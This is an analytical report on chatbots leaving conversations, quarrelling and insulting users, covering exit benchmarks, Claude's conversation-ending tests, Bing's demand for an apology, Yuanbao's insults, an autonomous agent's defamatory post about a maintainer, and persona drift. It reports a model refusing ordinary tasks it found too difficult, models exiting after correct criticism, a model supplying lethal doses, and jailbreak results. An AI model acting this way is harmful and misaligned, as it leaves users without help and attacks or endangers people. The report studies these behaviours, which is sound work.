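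Every BailBench prompt is a single message, which is the benchmark's main limitation for explaining quarrels. Ensign and colleagues include abusive users in their list of exit types, with the example "I hate you dumb AI you don't know anything", but the benchmark leaves this category out, along with repeated requests and most roleplay. They say that long, frustrating technical support chats and users who become more hostile over time still need study. The WildChat and ShareGPT experiments could include such conversations, but the researchers did not measure the effect of sustained abuse separately.

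### Leaving and refusing at different rates

Models left without refusing anything in up to 13% of the real conversations, which suggests that leaving is not just a stronger form of refusing.

For the tool and the string, that figure assumes that whether the model leaves is independent of whether it refuses. The researchers ran each prompt without an exit to see how often the model refused, then multiplied the probability of not refusing by the probability of leaving.

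The formula works only if refusing and leaving are independent for a given prompt. Suppose a model refuses half the time and leaves half the time. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, for leaving without refusing. The true figure is zero if the model leaves exactly when it would otherwise have refused, and 50% if it leaves only when it would have complied.

On BailBench, most models left without refusing in less than 2% of cases. The rate rose when the researchers placed a jailbreak before each prompt, from between 0 and 2% to as much as 34% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Some increase is inevitable when jailbreaks reduce refusals, because exits that used to come with a refusal now count as exits without one. But jailbreaks also tended to raise the overall rate of leaving, which is harder to explain if leaving and refusing have the same cause.

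Results were less consistent for three versions of Qwen3-8B whose weights other developers had altered to suppress refusals. Exits without refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31% with some exit methods, but with the inserted question, two of the three versions left less often than the original model. Across all the tested models, those that refused more often did not clearly leave more often, although the statistical tests were inconclusive.

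Models can also refuse a request without leaving the conversation. When a user claimed to have planted a bomb in a crowded building and asked for help covering up the evidence, models refused but stayed. The researchers attribute this to the possibility that a model that stays might talk the user out of it. A company that trains a model to refuse a certain request therefore can't assume that the model will leave or that it will stay.

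### Corrections and another model's refusals

Some exits closely resemble the chatbot behavior that users complain about. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out a mistake, and a user would probably think it couldn't take criticism. When the researchers asked the model why it had left, it wrote that leaving ensured "the user would not continue to receive incorrect information from me".

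This explanation may be wrong, but it shows that the same exit could have at least two causes, wounded pride or a loss of confidence, and the exit alone doesn't favour either. Ensign and colleagues consider such exits undesirable. They also list exits after messages in capital letters and after a discussion of writer's block, where the model said such an emotional topic was difficult to handle.

On BailBench, the researchers placed an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 in the transcript and then asked the tested model whether it wanted to leave. Strangely, many models left more often after these answers than after their own. GPT-4's answer was usually its stock refusal, and other models often left after it.

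A model might be imitating the character that wrote the refusal, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 themselves left much less often, which counts against that explanation. Stock wording can't fully explain the result either, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were fairly varied and had a similar effect. Ensign and colleagues say they have no good explanation yet. When someone switches models mid-chat, the first model's refusals may affect whether the second one stays.

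### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had already run three tests of its own that relate to leaving conversations. It describes them in the model's system card, a report on its testing.

In the first test, Claude saw two tasks at a time and completed the one it preferred. Anthropic used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, in which a task gains points when Claude chooses it over another. The average rating of the opt-out tasks, such as "Do nothing", served as a neutral baseline. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% scored below this baseline, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. Claude would usually rather do nothing than help with something harmful. But the test offered doing nothing as an option, and the tasks involved no hostile users.

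Anthropic also screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model for signs of distress, and found them in 1,382 (0.55%). Repeated requests for harmful or graphic content were the most common cause. Technical failures were another, often combined with growing user frustration. More conversations, 1,787, showed signs of extreme happiness. Both counts are based on what the model wrote, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the words have any connection to experience.

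In the most relevant test, Anthropic gave Claude a way to end conversations with 850 simulated users. Another Claude model played the users, and the conversations fell into 18 categories, including abusive behaviour, nonsensical chats and legal advice. Anthropic measured how many conversations in each category Claude ended before the seventh turn. Claude most often ended those involving harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often those about coding, legal questions or explanations of concepts.

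The system card includes a conversation with an abusive user as a representative example. The user opens by asking why Claude gave "such a stupid answer", although there has been no earlier answer. Claude apologises and asks what the question was. After a second round of insults, it offers again to help, says that continuing in this direction won't be productive, and ends the conversation. It takes only two replies and gives no separate warning, so it leaves much sooner than the rules for the released tool allow. This suggests that much of the restraint users see in the app comes from Anthropic's rules.

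According to Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the behaviours in these tests arose mainly when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. The two-reply example is a fairly mild case of such persistence.

An exit need not be a sign of distress, since a model may leave simply because the conversation seems finished. The limit was set at the seventh turn, the average point at which two copies of Claude ended a conversation with each other when they could stop at any time. Those conversations were warm, with long discussions of consciousness and many expressions of gratitude, and the copies typically brought them to a natural close.

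Anthropic's test also had design weaknesses. The company deliberately included extra users with troubling behaviour, so the results can't give a rate for ordinary chats. A Claude model playing a user may also produce abuse that another Claude model recognises more easily than a real person's.

### Stated preferences in 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic was also asking a model about being unable to leave conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation. Mythos Preview said it would like a conversation-ending tool everywhere it runs. In separate interviews, it objected that Claude Code didn't have one, so Anthropic probably extended the tool to Claude Code between April and October 2026.

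When the interviews turned to abusive users, however, the model said it would usually rather try to help them than leave. Another test also suggests that the wish to leave is weak. Anthropic asked five models to choose between improvements to their own situation and minor help for a user, such as saving someone several hours of work. On average, they chose the ability to end interactions over helping the user only 23% of the time, the lowest figure for any improvement, compared with 88% for lasting relationships.

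The wording of the question influenced the answers. Mythos Preview chose an improvement over minor helpfulness in 83% of comparisons when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and in 59% when the team wasn't mentioned. Other self-reports also change with context. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that the model estimated a 41% chance that it has moral status, but lowered this to 15–35% when it had access to internal documents. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that another Claude model "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". That is a commentator's interpretation, but it is a good reason to give more weight to what models do with an exit than to what they say about it.

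Anthropic also studied how current Claude models express emotion with real users, and found negative emotion in 1.7% of claude.ai conversations. Of these, 97% involved a failed task and criticism from the user, while only 8.6% involved strongly abusive language. In the Opus 4 tests, by contrast, harmful and sexual requests led to the most exits. So the conversations in which a model sounds most unhappy aren't necessarily the ones it would leave.

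Training appears to have changed how Claude sounds when users keep criticising it. In simulated chats, Opus 4 and 4.1 apologised normally for a mistake at first, but expressed increasing distress if the criticism continued. Later models, including Mythos Preview, tended not to escalate this way.

### A model that tolerated insults

The only one of these studies to test repeated verbal abuse in a systematic comparison is a small one. Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, an independent researcher's self-published paper, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without an exit tool in 208 conversations. Each followed a script of five to eight user messages, and the scripted user never backed down. The system prompt included rules for the tool similar to Anthropic's own. These are the results for the 96 conversations with the tool:

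| What the user did | Conversations | Ended by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the model to end the chat | 12 | 12 |
| Repeated a harmful request | 16 | 8 |
| Sent pointless messages in a loop | 8 | 2 |
| Was rude but focused on a task | 12 | 2 |
| Insulted the model repeatedly | 16 | 0 |
| Claimed authority over the model | 12 | 0 |
| Begged the model not to leave | 12 | 0 |
| Was in serious distress | 8 | 0 |

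In one of the abusive conversations, the user asked for a haiku about autumn, called the result trash and kept insulting the model. It wrote more haiku without mentioning the insults. When the user finally called it a "garbage program", it replied, "I'm here. What do you need?"

Zero exits out of 16 doesn't prove that the model never leaves over abuse. A model that left 17% of abusive conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of leaving none in 16 independent runs. These runs also reused the same few scripts, so they provide less information than 16 different quarrels would. The two exits from merely rude conversations are too few to suggest that the model is more likely to leave over rudeness than over abuse.

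The result differs from the Opus 4 example, where Claude left after two insulting messages. The two cases used different models and instructions. Mehta told Sonnet 4.6 to leave only as a last resort, and a user who still wants a haiku gives the model something productive to do.

Having the tool did not make the model firmer while it stayed. Another copy of Sonnet 4.6, which was not told whether the tool had been available, rated the model's efforts to appease the user in abusive conversations 0.47 points higher on a five-point scale when the tool was available. The 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.92, so the effect could be close to zero. The rater and the tested model may also share blind spots, although a second Claude model's check of some transcripts supported the main findings.

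The tool did not protect against harmful requests that the model failed to recognise. In one conversation, a user who claimed to be a medical student asked for lethal doses of common painkillers. The model did not treat the request as harmful, so instead of leaving, it supplied a table of doses and repeated it several times.

### From an offered exit to an unprompted one

These experiments show that leaving is partly a trained tendency. The models most often left over harmful requests, which companies train them to refuse, and Sonnet 4.6 largely followed the rules in its prompt. But training can also have effects that nobody planned. Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left on almost every kind of prompt, while a larger Hermes model did not, although the same company trained both on the same data after the first stage of training. Ensign and colleagues suspect that something damaged the smaller model during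 training.

It is harder to say whether a preference for leaving is emergent. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's wishes about its situation emergent because it did not directly train the model to have them. But a wish for a way to leave could easily be a by-product of training on the constitution, which includes a passage on wellbeing and boundaries.

Tests that offer a model an exit can't show whether it would look for one on its own, because the offer introduces the idea of leaving and gives the model an approved way to do it. These tests estimate how likely a model is to leave once it has the option. Unprompted endings depend on how likely it is to try to stop when nobody has mentioned stopping, which could be far lower.

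A study could look for models' unprompted attempts to leave conversations in which they have no exit option. Mehta had 112 such conversations, but rated them for qualities such as firmness and appeasement and didn't count requests to stop.

The closest evidence comes from several users inside Anthropic, who reported that Mythos Preview had given up on a task, saying that it was too difficult and that it did not want to continue. It kept refusing after several more messages. Anthropic's automated monitoring for emotion missed these cases, but the company received enough reports to suspect they were not isolated. The model refused tasks rather than leaving conversations, but these cases show that a model can say it wants to stop, and no user reported having offered it that choice.

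## Quarrels and demands for apology that nobody scripted

The best-known case of a chatbot demanding an apology began with a question about cinema times. In February 2023, a Bing user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. Fortune (2023) reported on 14 February that Bing said the film was not yet showing because its release date, 16 December 2022, was in the future. Bing had the current date right but placed it before the release date: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022".

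Bing then changed its claim about the year to match its mistake. When the user objected, Bing wrote, "I'm very confident that today is 2022, not 2023", and offered to show its evidence, according to Fast Company Middle East. The user pointed out that their phone showed 2023, and Bing suggested the phone had a virus.

As the user persisted, Bing moved from disputing the date to criticizing the user. It called them "wrong, confused, and rude", and added, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." gHacks' *Bing is broken* also quotes it as saying the user had lost its trust and respect. Upworthy reports that Bing finally listed things the user could do to help, starting with an admission, and demanded an apology.

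The evidence for this is a set of screenshots. Jon Uleis posted them on Twitter on 13 February, but he described an argument with "a user", so he was probably passing on somebody else's chat. Fortune wrote that users had "allegedly" shared such conversations. The reports also quote the chat slightly differently, with Bing accusing the user of "bad intention" in gHacks and "bad intentions" in Upworthy.

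The exchange is still probably genuine. Harry McCracken, an editor at Fast Company, had his own dispute with Bing, and Microsoft offered explanations for the strange behaviour that people reported. But screenshots can leave out earlier messages, so we can't be sure what came before the question about the film.

### Four explanations for Bing's behaviour

One explanation is that Bing was continuing an argument. After it wrote that a December 2022 release was in the future, claiming that it was still 2022 kept its answers consistent. The user's corrections then turned the conversation into a quarrel, and quarrels in human writing often become personal. The Decoder reports that Bing gave the correct date when asked directly, which suggests that the earlier messages led Bing to repeat the mistake.

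This doesn't explain why Bing first made the mistake. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* mentions that a user got Bing to say its training data ended in 2021. If it did, the texts Bing learned from would have described the film as a future release.

Every chatbot continues text, however, and most apologize when corrected. A second explanation is that Microsoft had not tuned Bing well enough to keep it polite when a user disagreed. Willison (2023) found a Microsoft forum thread from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, in which a user in India complained about rudeness from a new Bing chat mode. The chatbot had told the user, "I do not need or want your feedback." Bing's hostility therefore began before journalists and testers tried to provoke it in February 2023.

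Bing might also have been instructed to defend itself. Its known rule about ending confrontations doesn't explain this exchange, because Bing kept arguing, and we know of no instruction to demand an apology. Microsoft could have worded the instructions differently at the time, but then we would expect similar demands whenever a user contradicted Bing, even in the second message of a chat.

Microsoft blamed long conversations and soon limited the number of turns. TweakTown summarised its explanation as blaming users for "an overwhelmingly lengthy bombardment of questions". That explanation fits Bing's two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, but the reports of the Avatar exchange don't mention a long chat before the quarrel. Prakash (2023) describes another case, in which Bing said it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user asked it several questions and then identified themselves as a journalist.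 The revelation may have mattered more than the number of questions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the Avatar exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the argument | Hostility grows with the quarrel and disappears if the earlier messages are deleted | Good: Bing began calmly and knew the date when asked directly |
| Weak tuning | A better-tuned model stays polite when given the same transcript | Good: users had seen similar hostility in November 2022 |
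| An instruction to defend itself | Hostility starts with the first disagreement and stops when the vendor removes the instruction | Poor: no such instruction is known |
| A long conversation | Long friendly chats also go wrong, while short quarrels stay civil | Poor: the reports don't mention a long chat |

The most likely cause is a combination of the first two. The mistaken date and the corrections started a quarrel, and Bing's tuning was too weak to keep the chatbot from continuing it. The demand for an apology would then be emergent, unless Microsoft had accidentally rewarded Bing for standing its ground.

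### ChatGPT in a parking dispute

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, the linguists Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper at Lancaster University tested whether a chatbot matches the hostility of a conversation. They used five real arguments from YouTube about parking spaces. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT everything the people had said so far and asked for the most plausible next response by a particular speaker.

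They then scored each turn for impoliteness, giving two points for a conventional insulting phrase, one for each insulting word and one for the use of "you", with an adjustment for length. Before the adjustment, "idiot" on its own scores three points and "you idiot" scores four.

ChatGPT was about half a point less impolite per turn than the people in the videos. It used indirect insults such as sarcasm more often, in 27% of its turns compared with 9% of theirs. When a man threatened to smash another man's glasses into his face, ChatGPT's suggested reply was "real tough guy, aren't you?" The actual reply was a string of obscenities.

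But ChatGPT became ruder as the arguments went on. Its score rose by 0.08 points per turn, or about one point every 12 or 13 turns, and it eventually wrote insults and a threat to scratch somebody's car with a key. The paper gives an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.14 for this estimate, which doesn't include 0.08, so the 0.1 may be a misprint for 0.01.

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the memory of a hostile conversation can override a model's safeguards. The experiment shows that ChatGPT could continue a quarrel in the style of its participants, as the first explanation of Bing's behaviour requires. It doesn't show that ChatGPT would insult its own user, because the researchers had asked it to write lines for angry motorists, and a polite answer would often have been a poor prediction of what they would say.

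The score may also have risen because ChatGPT matched the hostility of the latest message each time, which would be a simpler explanation than memory. People in such disputes tend to become more hostile over time, so by the later turns ChatGPT was responding to worse insults. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to present the same insult with and without the preceding argument.

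OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the study used GPT-4o, an older model that is no longer available. We can therefore conclude less from it about current versions of ChatGPT, but the result is still relevant to how safety tuning can fail, because GPT-4o was widely used and had been extensively tuned for safety.

Hostility can also appear suddenly. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) had language models debate each other about Bangla slurs and rated how far each debate escalated. Every model averaged between 1.02 and 1.05, yet every model reached the maximum of 5 in some debates. Escalation depended more on a single word than on a gradual build-up, and four expressions produced the maximum in all 60 pairings of models. The debates usually produced repetitive moralising or refusals, which a user might experience as a stock deflection.

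### How a model's persona drifts

A quarrel may also change the character that a model presents. Researchers can study this through the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method called persona vectors. Starting from a description of a trait, researchers collect responses that express it and responses that don't, then subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other:

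v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The result is a vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also measure how far the activations lie in that direction during a conversation. With a vector for hostility, they might see a change before the model writes its first insult.

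Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this idea from single traits to whole characters. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but the team studied three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They combined five prompts for each role with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses per role, and used a second model to check whether the responses fitted the role.

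In all three models, the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the normal assistant minus those of the models fully playing other roles. When they repeated the analysis with traits instead of characters, "calm" and "methodical" were near the assistant's end of the main dimension, and "flippant" and "bitter" were near the opposite end. A model that moves away from the assistant's end could therefore become more hostile, but it could also become poetic or mystical.

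To see when models move away from the assistant persona, the team ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. Each conversation had up to 15 turns, and another model played the user. The models stayed close to the persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the model was on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the most recent message. This is evidence that a conversation's length is not enough on its own to move the model, though a long conversation can lead users to send messages they would not have sent at the start.

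The team also asked Qwen to play a role and then gave it a harmful request. How often it complied correlated moderately with how far the role had moved it from the assistant. The role itself mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant makes bad behaviour more likely but doesn't determine what kind.

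To prevent the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 5, for example, and the model's activations fall to 3, the program adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. It leaves a value of 7 unchanged. With the best settings, this reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on the team's tests of ability.

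None of the four areas involved a hostile user. The closest examples are messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, such as "You're still hedging", which did cause drift. These are more like Roose's questions to Bing about its rules than a dispute about a film. Lu and colleagues found that practical questions kept models close to the assistant persona, so their work doesn't readily explain how the Avatar exchange began. It might explain the later messages, when the argument was about Bing itself.

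Other studies suggest that long conversations can bring a model back towards its default behaviour. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) instructed three models to be sarcastic or cold and followed their conversations for up to 100 turns. With both styles, the models moved back towards their defaults. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models given a character also became more like the same models without one as the conversation continued. They refused more unsafe requests, but when the conversation focused on the character, they also refused more harmless ones.

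These results and the finding that models drift away from the assistant persona can both be true, because they measure drift from different starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Llama 2 drifted significantly from an assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed reason is that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer. It then returns to its trained default unless the conversation pushes it elsewhere.

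A long chat might therefore weaken a well-tuned model's adherence to an instruction to be sarcastic. If Bing's training had left it argumentative and its instructions were restraining it, a long chat could instead have made it more argumentative. Microsoft's explanation would then be partly right, but the length of the chat would only have exposed a problem with the tuning.

None of these studies measured demands for an apology. Anthropic's test of Claude under repeated criticism probably comes closest, but it measured distress. Persona drift could plausibly have led Bing to demand an apology, but nobody has tested this directly.

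### Yuanbao's insults

In January 2026, Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, insulted a user who had not quarrelled with it. The user, who posted as Jianghan, had asked it to fix a website feature that no longer responded when people double-clicked an emoji. Yuanbao called the request "stupid" and told him to "get lost", according to the AI Incident Database. It also told him to use a plugin if he wanted an emoji feature. EyeShenzhen (2026) quotes another line, in which it accused him of wasting other people's time every day.

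The evidence here is better than for the Avatar exchange. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that Jianghan shared screenshots and a screen recording, and that the chatbot had insulted him twice within two hours. Tencent checked its logs and apologised. It called the replies "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and said the user had done nothing to trigger them. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) adds that the company ruled out human intervention and promised to improve the model.

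Some users had thought employees were writing Yuanbao's replies because its style was so personable, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), and the statement about human intervention addressed that suspicion. Tencent could use its logs to show that no employee typed the insults, although outsiders have to take the company's word for it. But people also write system prompts and choose training data, and Tencent didn't say in its statement whether either contributed.

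Calling an event "low-probability" doesn't explain why it happened. Random word selection can occasionally produce a rude opening, which makes further rudeness more likely. This could explain a single outburst, but two in one session are harder to attribute to chance. If one reply in a million were abusive, independently of the others, and Jianghan received 50 replies in those two hours, the chance of at least two abusive replies would be about one in 800 million.

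Even across ten million similar sessions, we would expect only about 0.01 double insults. So either abuse was much more common in conversations like his, or the first insult made the second more likely. If both occurred in the same chat, the first could have had this effect because it stayed in the conversation history. Tencent could check this by deleting the first insult from the transcript and generating the next reply many times.

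Even if the user did nothing wrong, his messages could have influenced the reply. He had repeatedly asked for changes to code, and the model may have learned from programmers who complained about such requests. Another of Yuanbao's replies, "Can't you debug it yourself?", would fit an argument between an impatient programmer and a client. Persona drift like that measured by Lu and colleagues is a less obvious explanation, because their models stayed close to the assistant persona when discussing code.

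A second incident made Tencent's explanation less convincing. On Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive picture and tried several times to revise it. Yuanbao replaced the greeting with an obscenity about his mother. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that the company now blamed abnormal outputs in multi-turn conversations.

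Both users had asked for repeated revisions, which suggests a condition that makes the insults more likely, though two incidents among a large number of users could be rare. Tencent's second explanation also suggests such a condition and resembles Microsoft's account of Bing, but it doesn't establish whether the number of turns, the repeated corrections or something in the training was responsible.

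### The coding agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its proposal. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It had proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

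The roughly 1,100-word post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes the agent as saying nothing was wrong with its code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use anyway.

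The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. He said he gave it very little guidance, mostly in messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". He also said he neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. His published statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it stands between two denials, so he probably left out the word "not".

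He also released the agent's "soul" document, which describes its personality and is part of its instructions. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions. It also included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" under the heading "Don't stand down". An agent that follows these lines could easily treat a rejection as something to fight.

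But the document contained no instruction to attack anyone. It stated a preference for "charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" began with an instruction not to be an asshole. According to the operator, the agent had instructions to push back and to blog about its work, but it chose the target, the accusations and the occasion itself. If so, the attack was partly instructed and partly emergent.

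It is also unclear who wrote the line about not standing down. OpenClaw's default document includes the sentence "This file is yours to evolve", and the agent can edit the file as it works. The operator said he didn't know when the line had appeared. If the agent added it, the attack followed a written instruction that didn't come from a person. If the operator added it, he made such a conflict more likely, even if he didn't intend one.

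Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without being told to, 20% that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for autonomy includes a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity that included the proposal, the attack and a later apology. The posts also contained invented facts and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them.

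Much of this evidence shows that a model wrote the text, but that would be equally true if the operator had asked for it. The operator could send messages throughout those 59 hours, and nobody has published logs of them. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator's account and the soul document could be made up. His odds are a careful personal estimate from the person who was attacked, and they leave a substantial chance that the operator instructed the behaviour.

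It is also unclear how much the model's training contributed. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator switched between several companies' models. Unless researchers know which model wrote the post, they can't test how it responds to the same rejection with and without the soul document.

The cause of the agent's apology is no clearer. The operator said he replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent told him about the negative reactions. If that message came before the apology, the agent may have been following his instruction. It may also have been responding to the public criticism, or writing what usually comes next in a story about someone who has gone too far. The attack stayed online after the apology, which Shambaugh takes as a sign that the operator wasn't closely involved.

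## How to find the cause of a particular episode

The following steps start with the easiest, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. Working quickly also matters, because a vendor can change its prompt or model at any time.

### Save the conversation before testing anything

The user should first save the whole conversation as text, including any messages they edited and replies they regenerated. They should do this before asking the chatbot to explain itself, because every new message changes the history the model receives. A screen recording is also useful if text appeared and then vanished.

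The record should include the date and time, the product, the subscription, the model's name and anything the user has set up and perhaps forgotten. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 lists several features that can affect a reply, such as memory from earlier chats, written preferences about tone and a chosen writing style. Someone who asked for blunt answers six months ago may have caused the rudeness themselves. They can check by repeating the conversation several times with memory and custom instructions switched off.

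A full log can quickly settle some cases, for example by showing that the user had asked the chatbot to play an irritable character. But the log doesn't necessarily contain everything the model received, such as the reminders Anthropic may send to Claude.

### Search for the wording and the prompt

The next step is to search the web and user forums for the chatbot's exact sentence, in quotation marks. If other users got the same sentence in unrelated conversations, it is probably either a stored message or a phrase that training made almost certain. Other signs of a stored message, such as vanishing text, can help show which. A user with some technical skill can also search the web page's code for the sentence. If it is there, a developer wrote it, but the vendor may still store it on a server if it isn't.

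The next step is to find the system prompt that applied on that day. This is easiest for Claude, because Willison (2026) turned Anthropic's archive of system prompts into a version history, as described in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. He used Claude Code to split the archive into one file per model and date each change by when it was published, so the user can see exactly which lines changed between two dates.

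The relevant system prompt is the one in use when the episode happened, since a vendor can change the prompt without changing the model, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 in November 2026. A line that permits or requires the behaviour is only a possible cause until the tester removes it and checks whether the behaviour stops. If the published prompt has no such line, an unpublished part may still contain one.

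### Rerun the conversation many times

Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, repeating an exchange once provides little evidence. The tester should regenerate the strange reply at least 20 times, each time from the point just before it. An API is best because the tester can send the complete history, including the model's own earlier replies. In an app, the tester may have to retype the user's messages, and the model's new answers can change the course of the conversation.

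A tester needs to decide in advance what counts as the behaviour. "Perhaps we should leave it there" may or may not count as ending the conversation, and a tester who decides afterwards can easily favour the answer they expected. Ideally, somebody who doesn't know how each reply was produced should do the counting.

If the behaviour appears in 18 of 20 runs, something that is the same in every run is producing it, which could be the prompt, the training or the conversation. If it appears once in 200 runs, chance played a large part in the original episode.

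If the behaviour doesn't recur in 300 independent runs, the tester can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no recurrence would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For other numbers of runs without a recurrence, dividing three by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit on the rate.

A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 cases in a million similar conversations. At a true rate of 0.1%, a tester would see no cases in 300 runs about 74% of the time. So failing to reproduce an episode is poor evidence that somebody faked the screenshot. The calculation assumes that each run starts without any memory of the others, and it applies only to the conversation that the tester repeated.

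### Remove the prompt, then a single line

The tester can now run the conversation without a system prompt. If the behaviour continues at the same rate, the prompt probably didn't cause it. If it stops, it probably depended on some part of the prompt, and the tester can restore the prompt without the suspect line.

This test works well on Claude because Anthropic says that updates to its app prompts do not apply to the API. An API request therefore starts without the app's instructions, and the tester can add the published prompt with or without a suspect line, such as the one about insisting on kindness that Willison quoted.

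For most other chatbots, a tester can leave out the system prompt but can't be sure of restoring the right one. Grok may be an exception, since xAI began publishing its prompt.

Claude's published prompt doesn't include the rules for the conversation-ending tool, so a tester who wants to study endings has to supply a similar tool. A reasonable starting point is the description that Claude Opus 4 received in 2025, which Ensign and colleagues quote. The wording should stay the same in every run, because the way researchers offer an exit affects how often models take it.

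xAI used the same method in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update had accidentally added old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. The company ran "multiple ablations", meaning that it removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed. It blamed three lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said this line had led Grok to continue the hate speech in a thread instead of responding responsibly.

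This is better evidence than a guess from reading the prompt, because xAI could test the actual system. But the statement, which Willison (2025) also reproduces, gives no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell whether the three lines caused nearly all of the behaviour or only some of it.

### An invented example with 40 runs

Suppose that a user complains angrily about a broken spreadsheet formula, and the chatbot closes the chat. The system prompt includes the line "End the conversation if the user is hostile." A tester repeats the last turn 20 times with this line and 20 times without it, and changes nothing else. The chatbot can use its conversation-ending tool in all 40 runs. These are the invented results:

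| | Chat ended | Chat continued |
|---|---|---|
| With the line | 14 | 6 |
| Without the line | 2 | 18 |

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this difference would be if the line had no effect. In that case, the 16 endings would be distributed at random among the 40 runs. The probability of exactly this split is

C(20,14) × C(20,2) / C(40,16) ≈ 0.00012

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the more extreme splits, and the equally uneven ones in the opposite direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0002. Chance alone would produce such an uneven result about once in 4,000 experiments, so the line almost certainly made endings more common.

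The two rates, unlike the p-value, give an estimate of the probability that the line caused the original ending. Without the line, the chatbot ended 10% of the chats, so at most about two of the 14 endings would have happened anyway. The line was therefore necessary for at least 12 of the 14, or 86%. This estimate is rough because 20 runs is a small sample. The true rate without the line could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and at 32% the 86% would fall to about 55%.

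The two remaining endings show that the model can end this chat without that particular instruction. It may have been responding to the tool's description, another line in the prompt or the quarrel, or training may have given it a tendency to end chats.

Finding out which would take many more runs. If the tester also removed the insults and the endings fell from two in 20 to none, the p-value would be 0.49, which is no evidence of a difference. With 100 runs in each group, a fall from ten to none would give a p-value of about 0.002. A tester who removes ten different lines one at a time should also require stronger evidence for each, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

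### What else differs between the app and the API

The app has the system prompt and the API doesn't, but comparing them doesn't isolate the prompt's effect because they differ in many other ways.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes. They list the places where the routes can differ:

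- the user's account, including experiments the vendor may be running on some users
- custom instructions, memory and earlier messages
- the vendor's hidden instructions
- settings for randomness and for how long the model reasons
- the servers that run the model
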